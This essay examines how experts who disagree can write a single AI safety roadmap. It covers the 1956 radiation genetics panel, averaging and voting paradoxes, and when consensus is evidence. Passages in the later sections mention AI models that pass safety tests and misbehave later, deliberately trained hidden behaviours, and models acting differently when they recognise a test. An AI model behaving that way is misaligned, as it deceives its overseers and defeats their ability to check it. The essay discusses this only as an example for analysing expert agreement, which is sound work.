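# Writing one technical AI safety roadmap from experts who disagree

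## What can go wrong when disagreeing experts write one document?

A roadmap here is a document in which experts set out which research a field should do, and in what order or with what share of effort. A technical AI safety roadmap does this for research on keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Governments, funders and AI companies want such documents because money and skilled researchers are scarce, and few officials can judge the research for themselves. But the experts who would write one disagree about how large the dangers are, how soon they will arrive and which research would help. Experts in medicine, climate science and radiation protection have also had to write single documents despite disagreeing, and one unusually well documented attempt dates from 1956.

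### The 1956 genetics panel

In the mid-1950s, American scientists were arguing in public about whether fallout from atomic bomb tests would damage human heredity. The US National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, launched a broad study of atomic radiation and gave the genetic question to a separate panel. Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, chaired the panel. Twelve of its sixteen members were geneticists, including Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations.

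In February 1956 Weaver urged every geneticist on the panel to estimate the harm that would follow if the whole US population received 10 roentgens (then the usual unit of radiation exposure) to the reproductive organs. He asked each of them to give a range and explain their reasoning, so that the others could compare methods. The panel later recommended that same dose as the most that people should receive, on average, from man-made sources by the age of 30.

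In *Comment on PRM-20-28, 20-29 & 20-30* (2015), a filing with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the toxicologist Edward Calabrese used letters and transcripts to reconstruct what happened next. Nine of the twelve geneticists sent estimates. Tracy Sonneborn and James Neel refused because they thought nobody could make such an estimate reliably. Neel told Weaver he would "go down with flags flying and guns booming to the last". Calabrese found no record of what the twelfth, Clarence Little, did.

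James Crow, another member, collated the replies. His table covered six geneticists and gave the total damage expected among all descendants over ten generations, here in millions of people:

| Geneticist | Lowest | Most probable | Highest | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beadle | 0.1 | 2 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Glass | 0.1 | 4 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Crow | 0.25 | 5 | 72 | about 290 |
| Sturtevant | 0.6 | 6 | 60 | 100 |
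| Russell | 0.7 | 7 | 70 | 100 |
| Muller | 2.5 | 10 | 25 | 10 |

The panel reported the middle column more or less fairly. It said the best estimates clustered around 5 million, with four very close to that figure and two off by a factor of two. (Neel thought even this agreement came from shared assumptions.) The problem is in the outer columns. The panel's printed report put the six members' uncertainty at about a factor of ten in each direction, which is exactly right for Sturtevant and Russell. But Beadle's highest figure was a hundred times his best guess, while Muller stayed within a factor of four of his. Readers could not have known that the panelists differed so much in confidence.

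They also didn't see the other three estimates, which came from Milislav Demerec, Berwind Kaufmann and Sewall Wright. For the first generation alone, Demerec estimated about 5,200 affected children per 100 million births, Kaufmann about 195,000 and Wright about 50,000. The five geneticists in Crow's table who gave a first-generation figure averaged 275,000. Crow explained two of the omissions to Weaver. Demerec had worked from mutation rates in bacteria, and Wright, as Crow read him, had counted only conspicuous effects after birth. Calabrese found no stated reason for omitting Kaufmann's estimate.

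A draft of 19 March still gave a range of 5,000 to 20 million damaged children, which Weaver attributed to "our lamentable lack of information on human radiation genetics". Ten days later Crow warned him that limits so wide would leave readers with no confidence in the estimates. Crow wanted the panel either to omit them or to print one best figure or a narrow range. The panel voted on whether to print his table. Six members were for it, seven were against and two were indifferent, so the panel left it out.

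Calabrese calls this falsification of the research record, a charge he also makes in *Cancer risk assessment foundation unraveling*. He is a party to an ongoing dispute and argues that small doses of radiation can be beneficial. He wrote his filing to support petitions to drop the rule that harm rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level. In *Lessons to be learned from a contentious challenge to mainstream radiobiological science*, Jan Beyea reexamined the evidence and concluded that the panel had suppressed no calculations. Little, Vaillant and colleagues reject another claim, that today's no-threshold rule rests on data Russell gave the panel.

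The charge of fraud looks overstated, since Calabrese's own material allows for an innocent explanation. If Crow believed that Demerec and Wright had measured something else, putting their figures in the same table would have misled readers in a different way. It is harder to dispute that readers didn't get information that the panel had, although we know about the letters and the vote count mostly from Calabrese.

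The panel was also more open than its critics acknowledge. It told readers that some geneticists did not find this kind of calculation meaningful, mainly because a count of mutations is hard to translate into harm to people. It did not say who these geneticists were or how many there were. Neel had asked the panel to dissociate him from its numerical estimates and its recommended dose, but his name appears in the list of members like everyone else's. A separate version for the general public seems to have been received worse. According to *Ethical Issues in the US 1956 National Academy of Sciences* (2022), panel members complained privately that it contained critical mistakes and misrepresented their views.

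*Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), by the philosopher of science John Beatty, discusses a group of eminent scientists who preferred to print less than they knew. They weighed the benefits of consensus against those of reporting accurately how far they differed. The Overcoming Bias post *Masking Expert Disagreement* reprints passages in which Beatty discusses two motives for hiding disagreement. One is paternal, since the public supposedly does better when experts speak with one voice, as children supposedly do when their parents agree. The other is self-protective. When experts contradict each other in public, people may ask whether they know enough to be worth consulting. Experts can point to a good track record if they have one, but otherwise playing down the dispute may be the only way to win the public's confidence. The second motive should worry anyone planning an AI safety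 roadmap, because nobody has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophes.

### What "consensus" can mean

A minority view is a position that some, but no more than half, of the experts consulted hold for stated reasons. Manufactured consensus is agreement in a document that exceeds the agreement among the experts because of how the document was produced. A tired chair who wants a readable page can manufacture consensus as effectively as one acting in bad faith, so a reader of the 1956 report does not need to settle the argument between Calabrese and Beyea about motives.

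The word "consensus" itself covers at least three situations, and the genetics panel went through all of them.

In the simplest case, everyone believes the claim. The geneticists believed that even the smallest dose of radiation causes mutations. At the February meeting, Bentley Glass raised the possibility of a harmless threshold, but only as devil's advocate, and he soon added that the evidence against it convinced him too. Calabrese complains that the panel never examined the question properly, but its members still believed the claim.

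Experts can also "jointly accept" a claim, Beatty's phrase for when everyone agrees to let it stand as the group's position. A person can accept a text this way without believing all of it, much as a cabinet minister defends a budget after arguing against it in private. The six members who wanted Crow's table in the report lost by one vote, and the report went out as the work of the whole panel.

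The weakest situation is when nobody objects aloud. *Calabrese details reasons he is not satisfied with Science Magazine's "final" answer* (2015), a page on the website Atomic Insights, reproduces part of Neel's later memoir. Neel recalled that Wright was plainly unhappy with Muller's certainty in the first round of meetings but "had not pressed the issue to an impasse". When the panel met again three years later, Wright pressed the issue and wrote an essay for the 1960 report. By Neel's account, hardly anyone noticed the essay, since the 1956 report had already received the attention.

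A jointly written roadmap can hide how much its contributors agree. Suppose an AI safety roadmap with thirty names on it calls interpretability (the study of what goes on inside an AI model) a top priority. All thirty people may believe that. Or ten may believe it, while the other twenty accept the sentence because their own topics appear further down. Or the drafter may have given everyone a few days to object and received no objections. The sentence reads the same in each case, but a funder deciding where to put the next ten million dollars would want to know which case it was.

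### What experts disagree about

It matters just as much what sort of disagreement has gone missing, because what would resolve one sort does nothing for another.

Some disputes are about facts. In 1956 nobody had measured how many mutations a roentgen produces in human reproductive cells, so the geneticists extrapolated from mice and fruit flies and reached different estimates. A similar dispute in AI safety is whether a model that behaves well in every test will still do so when it has a real opportunity to escape its operators' control. Experiments can narrow such disputes, though this may take years.

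More data does not help when people differ about values. The panel acknowledged that its members might disagree about how to weigh one severely handicapped child today against slight handicaps spread over many people a hundred generations later. Two AI researchers could likewise agree on every probability but disagree about funding. One might spend the money on reducing a small chance of human extinction, and the other on helping people whom AI systems are harming now, such as someone wrongfully arrested because of a false face match.

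Experts can also run into trouble over definitions. *Of Epistemes and Insects* cites Crow's recollection, decades later, that the panel's major disagreement was over how to arrive at a risk estimate at all. Muller measured the damage by its effect on Darwinian fitness, roughly the ability to survive and leave offspring. Many members thought it misleading to equate that with human welfare. Muller saw the difficulty but knew no other way to capture the total effect far into the future, and the report ended in a compromise. A dispute about values lay beneath this one, as is often the case. In AI safety, "alignment" can mean that a system does what its developer intends, or that it acts ethically even where the developer would prefer otherwise. Two experts may argue about "alignment research" while favoring the same projects. It is worse if they sign the same sentence but mean different things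 by it, because the document then records an agreement that never existed.

Last, experts can disagree about which questions belong in the document. Neel, for example, thought the panel should print no number, and he had no rival number to offer. For AI, the obvious case is whether a technical roadmap should discuss halting the development of more powerful systems. A researcher who thinks this is the most important question can lose the argument when somebody drafts the table of contents, before any vote. Disagreements about scope are probably the hardest to see in the finished document, because writers can show a disagreement over a figure by printing a range, but a question they leave out doesn't appear at all.

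A single rating or probability doesn't show why experts disagree. An expert who gives a research area two points out of ten may doubt that the danger exists, care more about a different danger, understand the area's name differently, or think the area doesn't belong in the exercise.

### Four ways to produce the document

In the Delphi method, a group of experts answers a questionnaire anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, they see how the group answered and may revise their own answers. The organisers usually declare agreement wherever the share of matching answers reaches a set figure, called the consensus threshold.

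A consensus statement is a single text that a panel, a conference or a group of signatories publishes as its shared position. The drafters adjust the wording until enough people will sign it. Someone who still objects can sign anyway or decline.

In an adversarial collaboration, people on opposing sides of a dispute choose a test in advance whose result both sides will accept, or they write up their disagreement together. This is slow, and it requires opponents who are willing to work together for months.

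In an editor-led synthesis, a chair or a small writing team takes comments from many experts and decides the final text. The genetics panel came closest to this method, but added a vote at the end.

One test for all four is whether a reader can tell from the finished document alone who disagreed, how many they were, what they disagreed about and why. The 1956 report partly passes. An attentive reader could learn that some geneticists distrusted the counting of mutations, and roughly why, but not that Neel was one of them, that two geneticists had refused to give a figure, or that three had sent figures the panel did not print.

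To apply the test to an invented case, suppose ten experts have to write an AI safety roadmap together. Five put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, and the other five put it at 40%. They have already agreed on what counts as a catastrophe and over what period, so the gap doesn't come from different definitions. The first five expect developers to notice dangerous behaviour in testing and correct it in time. The other five think a sufficiently capable system could pass the tests and misbehave afterwards, and they would spend most of the money on ways of detecting that. Each group can give its reasons, and neither makes up more than half of the panel, so both hold a minority view by the definition above. The ten estimates average about 20%, but none of the experts believes the chance is close to that.

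## What do averages, votes and agreed wording leave out?

Suppose the chair of the invented ten-expert panel wants a single figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe. If five members say 1% and five say 40%, the mean is 20.5%. The median is also 20.5%, because it falls halfway between the fifth-lowest answer (1%) and the sixth (40%). Another common method, taking the geometric mean of the odds, gives about 7.6%. The chair could defend either figure, but neither is any member's estimate.

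### Averaging the estimates

Statisticians use the term "opinion pooling" for combining several people's probabilities into one. The simplest kind, linear pooling, is a weighted average:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ to pₙ are the experts' probabilities. The weights w₁ to wₙ cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Giving each of the ten experts a weight of one tenth produces the panel's mean of 20.5%.

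Logarithmic pooling, also called geometric pooling, works with odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p ÷ (1 − p), so 1% is 1 to 99 and 40% is 2 to 3. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the geometric mean of the experts' odds, which the last step turns back into a probability:

o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

P = o ÷ (1 + o)

The panel's two camps are the same size, so its pooled odds are the square root of (1/99 × 2/3), or about 0.082. This corresponds to a probability of 7.6%. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes this as averaging the logarithms of the odds, which explains the name.

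The choice of formula often makes little difference. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) imagine three epidemiologists who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be gone by 2030. Linear pooling gives 50% and logarithmic pooling about 49%. The results differ more when some experts give extreme figures. If the five AI experts at 1% lowered their estimate to 0.1%, the panel's mean would fall from 20.5% to about 20%, but the logarithmic figure would fall from 7.6% to 2.5%. A weighted average of the original estimates would also give 7.6% if the five experts at 40% shared only 17% of the weight. A chair who picks a formula is therefore also picking how much each camp counts, perhaps without noticing.

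One argument for logarithmic pooling is that it gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after the experts' estimates are combined. Suppose the panel learns of a warning sign that is four times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If each expert revises their own estimate by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for doing this) and the chair then takes the mean, the result is about 38%. If the chair instead applies the rule to the mean of the original estimates, the result is about 51%. Logarithmic pooling gives about 25% in either order. Dietrich and List note in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014) that when the order matters, someone could steer the group's figure by choosing when to release information.

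But logarithmic pooling has its own inconsistency, because its result can depend on how the outcomes are divided. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two forecasters who both put the chance of rain at 50%. One thinks light rain is twice as likely as heavy rain, and the other thinks the reverse. Pooling their answers on "rain" gives 50%. Pooling heavy rain, light rain and no rain separately, then adding the two rain figures, gives 48.5%. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula avoids both this problem and the one about the order of updating. It also mentions that some statisticians reply that a pooled figure is nobody's belief and so does not have to behave like one.

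The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues the opposite. It considers someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and has no idea which to trust. If exactly one figure is right, and each is equally likely to be, the probability is the plain average, 5.5%, rather than the 3.2% that logarithmic pooling would give. This reasoning seems to fit the AI panel better, because its two camps have rival theories about whether testing will catch dangerous behaviour. An outsider who thinks the two theories equally likely should put the chance of catastrophe at 20.5%.

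So a reader can reasonably adopt the mean as their own belief. For the panel, it is at most a figure that the members jointly accept, which Dietrich and List call a compromise. If a roadmap gives 20.5% as "the panel's estimate", readers could easily mistake it for a belief that the members share.

Ten experts who all answered 20.5% would produce the same mean and median as the divided panel. With the divided panel, though, a funder knows that an experiment on whether models can pass safety tests and misbehave later could move a reasonable estimate most of the way towards 1% or 40%. The funder couldn't tell from the average alone that the experiment would be so valuable.

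A histogram, a chart of how many experts gave each answer, would preserve the split by showing five answers at 1%, five at 40% and none in between. Elkin and Pettigrew also discuss pooling opinions into a range, which here would run from 1% to 40%. The range shows how far apart the camps are but not how large each one is, since nine experts at 1% and one at 40% would produce the same range. If a single expert moved from 1% to 40%, the median would jump from 20.5% to 40%, while the histogram would change by only one answer.

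Even a histogram leaves out the experts' reasons and how sure each of them is. The outer columns of Crow's unpublished table showed both in 1956. If the panel answers several questions and prints a separate histogram for each, readers also can't tell which answers came from the same person.

### When averaging makes a group more accurate

Despite all this, there is a good case for averaging. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, three people at a county fair guess the weight of a marrow. They say 100, 94 and 93 kilograms, and it weighs 91. Their squared errors are 81, 9 and 4, which average 31.3. The mean guess is 95.7, with a squared error of only 21.8. The mean wins this comparison whenever the guesses differ, because of an identity:

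squared error of the mean = average squared error of the guesses − average squared distance of the guesses from their mean

A funder who would otherwise pick one expert at random should therefore expect a smaller squared error from using the experts' mean estimate. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the mean will be more accurate than the best expert. At this fair, two of the three guessers came closer than the mean did.

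*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that simple averaging of real forecasts often beats more sophisticated methods, which tend to overfit past data. It adds that logarithmic pooling typically does even better, citing a 2014 comparison by Satopää and colleagues. Researchers can make such comparisons only on questions whose answers they eventually learn, so it is unclear how far the results apply to a catastrophe that has never happened.

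How much averaging helps depends on whether the experts make the same mistakes. Suppose ten experts have errors of the same typical size, with no tendency to guess too high or too low, and every pair of errors has correlation r. The typical error of their mean, as a share of one expert's error, is then:

√(r + (1 − r) ÷ 10)

If the errors are independent (r = 0), this comes to about 32%. If r is 0.5, it is 74%, and adding more similar experts can't bring it below 71%. If all ten experts make identical errors, the mean is no more accurate than any one expert's estimate. AI safety researchers read many of the same papers, so their errors are probably correlated. Neel similarly suspected that the geneticists agreed because they shared assumptions.

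Majority votes have the same weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out a theorem that the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and that, whatever the truth is, the voters' errors are independent. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right, the majority in a group of eleven is right about 75% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98% of the time. If they all copy one opinion leader, the figure stays at 60% however many people vote. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding independent voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

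Sometimes the mean isn't extreme enough. Dietrich and List imagine climate experts who all start with a low estimate and each reach 90% because of different private evidence. Their combined evidence justifies more than 90%, but the mean is still 90%. Dietrich and List therefore defend linear pooling as a fair way to represent a group's opinions, not as a way to combine its evidence. To choose a formula sensibly, a chair would need to know how much of the experts' evidence overlaps, which a list of ten probabilities doesn't show.

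### Voting on reasons or on conclusions

A roadmap has to answer many connected questions, and majority votes on such questions can contradict each other. Suppose three experts are deciding whether to recommend funding for automated alignment research, in which AI models do some of the work of making AI safe. They agree that it deserves funding if and only if models will soon be good enough to do the research and people will be able to check the results.

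| | Will models soon be good enough? | Can people check their work? | Fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert B | Yes | No | No |
| Expert C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert is consistent, yet a majority accepts each of the two premises and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts. Two of three judges may find that a valid contract existed, and a different pair may find that the defendant's conduct would have broken it. Only one judge then believes both and would hold the defendant liable.

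If the panel votes on the premises and lets the recommendation follow, its roadmap will list automated alignment research as a priority, on the grounds that models will soon be capable and people can check their work. Yet two of the three experts oppose making it a priority. If the panel instead votes directly on the recommendation, it will advise funders to spend the money elsewhere, but it will struggle to explain why, because a majority rejects each possible reason for saying no.

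With three premises, voting on each one can even commit a group to a conclusion that every member rejects. List and Pettit describe three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. One doubts that the danger is serious, another that the device works, and the third that they can afford the loss. All three therefore oppose the sacrifice, but each premise has two votes out of three, so voting on the premises would commit them to making it.

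A funder couldn't learn from either version of the roadmap what might lead experts B and C to support the research. B might support it after a convincing demonstration that people can check research written by AI, and C might after the release of a better model. A reader can work this out from the experts' rows in the table, but not from the bottom line.

Using probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. Suppose expert A gives each of two premises a 90% chance, B gives them 90% and 20%, and C gives them 20% and 90%. All three treat the premises as independent. The mean for each premise is 67%, which implies a 44% chance that both are true. But the experts' own probabilities that both are true are 81%, 18% and 18%, which average 39%. A funder who requires at least 40% would approve the research using the first figure and reject it using the second.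 In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, Dietrich and List (2014) develop a method that first pools the probabilities of basic claims, then uses the results to constrain the probabilities of claims that depend on them, though somebody still has to decide which claims are basic.

Changing the voting rule won't solve the problem in general. List and Pettit considered rules that work for every combination of consistent individual views and treat all members alike and all propositions alike. They proved that no such rule can guarantee a collective view that is consistent, takes a position on every question and includes everything that follows from it.

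In practice, groups give something up. They may let one person decide, settle some questions first and derive the rest, or take no position where support is too thin. List and Pettit report that a group's view will be consistent if the group adopts only claims supported by more than (k − 1)/k of its members, where k is the number of questions. For the three questions in the table, support must exceed two thirds. Every majority there is exactly two thirds, so the panel would adopt nothing.

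### Voting on rankings

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* connects the discursive dilemma to an older problem, also from Condorcet, that arises when groups vote on rankings. Suppose three experts rank interpretability, evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves) and control (ways of limiting harm from a model its developers don't trust).

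| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Interpretability | Evaluations | Control |
| Expert B | Evaluations | Control | Interpretability |
| Expert C | Control | Interpretability | Evaluations |

Two of three experts prefer interpretability to evaluations, two prefer evaluations to control, and two prefer control to interpretability, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the chair first puts interpretability against evaluations, interpretability wins and then loses to control. If the chair starts with evaluations against control, evaluations win and then lose to interpretability. If the chair starts with control against interpretability, control wins and then loses to evaluations. Whichever area enters last wins, so the chair can choose the "top priority" by choosing the order, even if every expert votes honestly.

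*Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller, 2015) includes a set of votes that can lead to an even worse outcome. Adapted to this panel, the example has a fourth area, watermarking (hidden marks that identify AI-generated content), which every expert ranks just below control. The chair holds a vote between evaluations and control, then between the winner and interpretability, then between that winner and watermarking. Watermarking wins, although all three experts would rather fund control.

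*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) describes a large flying club that was about to vote on which aircraft to own. Members disagreed strongly about a few hundred possible fleets. The researchers were members with preferences of their own, and they were able to shape the agenda. They concluded that in some circumstances a person can control a group's decision through the agenda alone, though they did not yet know how wide the range of such circumstances was.

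Majority votes on a divided panel can avoid cycles. If all the options lie along one scale, such as from present harms to distant ones, and each expert prefers options closer to their own position, an odd number of experts will always have a stable majority winner. But AI experts disagree about facts, values and scope at once, so their views may not fit one scale.

Voting on a roadmap chapter by chapter can also produce a document that no panel member would have chosen as a whole, even if a majority approves every chapter. In one of Miller's examples, five people vote on three yes-or-no issues. Each issue has a clear majority, but no voter agrees with the majority on all three.

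### Agreeing on the wording

Many panels avoid numbers and votes by redrafting a sentence until everyone can accept it. Redrafting is another way of combining opinions. An average moves the camps' figures towards the middle, whereas a redrafted sentence usually loses content until the most reluctant person will sign. The ten-expert panel might respond to four versions of one claim as follows (the counts are invented):

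| Claim | Willing signatories |
|---|---|
| Some AI models may pass safety tests and misbehave later. | 10 |
| Some AI models may pass safety tests and misbehave later, and governments should fund research on detecting this. | 8 |
| Some AI models may pass safety tests and misbehave later, and governments should fund research on detecting this and make it the largest item in their AI safety budgets. | 5 |
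| Some AI models may pass safety tests and misbehave later, and governments should fund research on detecting this, make it the largest item in their AI safety budgets and give it at least 60% of the money for three years. | 3 |

All ten experts can sign the bare warning because "may" fits both a 1% and a 40% estimate. Two of the experts who estimate 1% object to public funding because they expect developers to do this research anyway. The other three accept some funding but don't want it to be the largest item. Two of the experts who estimate 40% then refuse to commit to a fixed share for three years.

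Real panels would give different numbers, but the number of believers can't rise as the claim grows. Each version contains the previous one and adds something, so anyone who believes a longer version must also believe the shorter ones. Signatures are a little less predictable. Someone who believes the 60% version may refuse to sign the bare warning because it makes the problem sound minor.

All ten experts will sign the warning, but a funder can do very little with it because it contains no advice about money. The 60% version would settle a large part of the budget, but only three experts support it. Readers normally see one version and one list of names. Those who see the warning with ten names can't tell that only half the panel would make this research the largest item, and those who see the 60% version with three names can't tell that five more experts would support some public funding.

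The same trade-off appears when a Delphi study sets its consensus threshold, because fewer claims pass a higher one. List and Pettit warn that in most situations a group that acts only when its members largely agree would get nothing done. A panel that uses vague wording can still publish something. This may be worse for readers than publishing nothing, because they can notice a missing recommendation, but a sentence with "may" in it looks like a finding.

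## When is agreement among experts evidence that they are right?

All ten experts on the invented panel would sign a sentence warning that some AI models may pass safety tests and misbehave later. A funder who can't judge the research might believe the warning for that reason alone, since ten specialists seem unlikely to make the same mistake. The inference has three premises:

1. The experts agree that the claim is true.
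2. They would be much less likely to agree if the claim were false.
3. The claim was not wildly improbable before anyone heard from them.

If all three hold, the claim is probably true. Bayes' rule shows how much depends on each:

odds after learning of the agreement = odds before × (chance of agreement if the claim is true ÷ chance of agreement if it is false)

Suppose the funder gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, and thinks the experts had a 60% chance of agreeing on it if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Learning that they agree raises the claim's probability to about 86%. If they had a 40% chance of agreeing on a false claim, the probability would rise only to 60%. A funder who started at 5% would reach only 24%, even with the 60% and 10% figures.

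### Do the signatories believe the claim?

Thirty signatures on a paper may not represent thirty expert opinions, even though many journals require every author to endorse every part of a paper (Dang 2023, *Minority Reports*). Bright, Dang and Heesen (2017), in *A Role for Judgment Aggregation in Coauthoring Scientific Papers*, distinguish what a group reports from what it believes, and argue that co-authors don't have to believe everything they publish together. In a physics collaboration with thousands of members, some claims depend on expertise that most members lack, so it isn't realistic to expect all of them to agree.

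Three philosophers propose that co-authors first discuss the work for as long as they like. The paper should then assert each claim that a majority of them would support, with every author counting equally. Specialists get no extra votes on their own topics, because they should be able to persuade their colleagues with reasons. The philosophers followed this rule in their own paper, where a footnote confirms that each claim has the support of at least two of them.

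This rule would not help the three experts deciding whether to fund automated alignment research, because their majority votes contradict one another. Bright and colleagues accept that a team this divided may publish nothing. Members can also withdraw their names. In 2008, nearly a third of the roughly 600 scientists in one Fermilab collaboration did so over a preprint that some read as evidence of new physics. Both options are reasonable for a research team, but a panel that owes a government a roadmap by a fixed date can't easily choose to publish nothing.

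Under this rule, any sentence in a roadmap with thirty signatures could have as few as sixteen supporters.

Even sincere signatories may mean different things by the same words. In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller gives the example of the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. According to a study he cites, countries reached agreement there partly because each could interpret terms such as "family planning" and "reproductive rights" in its own way, which let them act as if they agreed.

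Experts don't have to be unanimous for their agreement to be evidence that they are right. Miller imagines a hundred people who each have a 95% chance of believing a claim. The chance that all hundred believe it is less than 1%, but the chance that at least ninety do is about 99%. So when a hundred experts publish a text with no recorded objections, readers have some reason to ask whether the drafting process produced the unanimity.

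### Would they have agreed anyway?

Whether agreement among experts is evidence that they are right depends partly on their independence, as it does for Condorcet's voters. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argues that another expert's agreement counts as further evidence only if that person reached the view at least partly independently. Miller thinks this undervalues groups whose members divide up the work and criticise each other's results. These members depend heavily on one another, but their joint conclusion may be better than any they could have reached alone.

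The philosopher Aviezer Tucker argues that shared knowledge is the best explanation of agreement within a group if the group is large, nobody coerced its members, and they have no common interest or bias that would explain the agreement instead. Soviet biologists' support for Trofim Lysenko's theories fails this test, because dissenters risked being sent to the Gulag.

Miller objects that people with different biases can still reach the same conclusion. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical scientists mistakenly agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. A prominent researcher had published an influential paper that seemed to refute the rival theory that bacteria caused them. Accepted physiology also suggested that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach. Drug companies were selling patented antacids for long-term use and had little interest in a one-time cure with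 antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium and then cured himself. He and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize for their work.

Experts may also agree on purpose, whether or not they know the answer. Miller's example is the 1956 genetics panel. He reports, citing Beatty, that the geneticists feared physicists would claim authority over radiation safety if the panel looked divided.

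To rule out such explanations, Miller sets three conditions, each of which a group can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Shared standards.** The experts use the same standards of evidence, the same formal methods and the same basic description of what they are studying. They can still interpret it differently. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics says about reality but use the same mathematics, so their consensus covers only what the mathematics predicts.
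- **Several lines of evidence.** Different kinds of evidence appear to support the claim, and the group isn't ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
- **Social diversity.** People with different backgrounds, employers and financial interests hold the view.

Miller defends the diversity condition with an imaginary case in which researchers agree that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. Chemical and epidemiological studies all seem to support this conclusion, but tobacco companies turn out to have helped fund every study. The evidence still looks varied, but the funding now explains the agreement better than the researchers' knowledge does.

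Jacob Stegenga disagrees, according to Miller's later review, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, because he thinks rigorous methods for assessing evidence can do this job and too much diversity may get in the way. Stegenga may be right about experts who can inspect the methods themselves. Most officials can't inspect them, though they can find out who paid for the research.

When a consensus fails Miller's conditions, the experts' agreement gives an outsider no further reason to believe them. The consensus may still be correct, and its members may have excellent reasons for it.

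### Testing an AI safety claim

The warning about AI models that pass tests and misbehave later meets some of these conditions better than others. It meets the condition of shared standards less clearly, because "misbehave" could refer to a chatbot that flatters its users or to a system that conceals a plan to escape human control. Experts with different cases in mind could all sign the warning. The panel would have to say which case it meant and what result would count against the claim.

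The evidence is more varied. Researchers have theoretical arguments that training could produce a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. They have also deliberately trained hidden behaviours into models to check whether safety methods remove them, and they have seen models act differently when a test was recognisable. This supports the claim that a model *may* pass a test and misbehave later. It is much weaker evidence of how often models in ordinary use will do so, partly because in some experiments the researchers trained the behaviour in themselves.

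Diversity is probably the weakest point, because many specialists in this area work for AI companies or depend on a few donors. Companies may like warnings that make their products sound powerful, and researchers may like warnings that attract grants, so they could form an accidental coalition like the one behind the acid theory. But companies also have a reason to reassure regulators that their tests work. The agreement would be stronger evidence if it included academics without such funding and researchers who think talk of catastrophe is exaggerated.

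A funder can take the experts' agreement as fair evidence that something may happen, but not that it has any particular probability. The agreement is even weaker evidence for a recommendation to spend 60% of a budget on detection, because that depends partly on which harms matter most. Technical expertise gives nobody special authority on that question.

### Accepting a claim that some members doubt

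Beatty and Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, think that demanding near-unanimity makes scientific deliberation worse and less open, which is a reason not to keep experts talking until they agree more fully. In their view, a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it, which improves when there is a minority that the others can't dismiss. They recommend "deliberative acceptance", in which the members jointly accept a claim and all of them, including those who still doubt it, agree that the deliberation was adequate.

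According to Miller's review, Beatty and Moore hold that effective criticism requires people who really believe the dissenting view. The 1956 panel did poorly by this standard, because Bentley Glass raised the idea of a harmless radiation dose only as devil's advocate.

The two members of the AI panel who objected to public funding for detection research could present their case, receive a written answer, and then say whether they had a fair hearing. If the roadmap prints the vote, the objection and their view of the hearing, readers can tell this outcome from one in which the two members kept quiet.

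The Many Smiles Collaboration, a psychology project, prepared for disagreement in a similar way. Dang describes how it brought together twenty-one laboratories to test the theory that facial expressions influence emotions, and deliberately included both supporters and critics. The members agreed that the paper would give the majority's opinion and that anyone with a substantial objection could publish it as a supplement. Nobody needed to, because the main text could cover the remaining disagreements. Since critics had an easy way to object, their silence is more informative than usual.

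Readers can also accept a claim without believing it. Moore and Beatty (2012) suggest in *Political Authority and Scientific Authority* that deferring to scientists can mean acting on what they say while continuing to question it. A parent can have a child vaccinated despite doubts. Likewise, a funder could pay for detection research on the panel's advice and still think the danger is remote.

A weakness of the proposal is that outvoted experts may call a hearing fair because they want to be invited back. They would then be under pressure to endorse the process instead of the claim. Miller is unsure whether the proposal would work in practice, and research on deliberation is mixed. He reports that Jürgen Habermas cites studies in which discussion leads groups towards the truth, while Cass Sunstein and Miriam Solomon cite others in which it makes groups more extreme. Sunstein and Solomon prefer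 to combine judgments that people formed independently. A chair could get some of the benefits of both discussion and independent judgment by collecting private answers before the discussion starts.

### Do researchers need to agree at all?

Solomon (2001), in *Consensus in Science*, argues that science has often progressed without consensus, so consensus has no special connection with truth or rationality. Her book *Social Empiricism*, as Miller explains it, proposes that theories should attract researchers in proportion to their empirical success, such as correct predictions or working technology. All researchers should back one theory only if it has all the success, which is rare. Solomon writes that in geophysics after Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift, good methods could establish at most that more than one theory deserved pursuit, not how to divide the effort among them.

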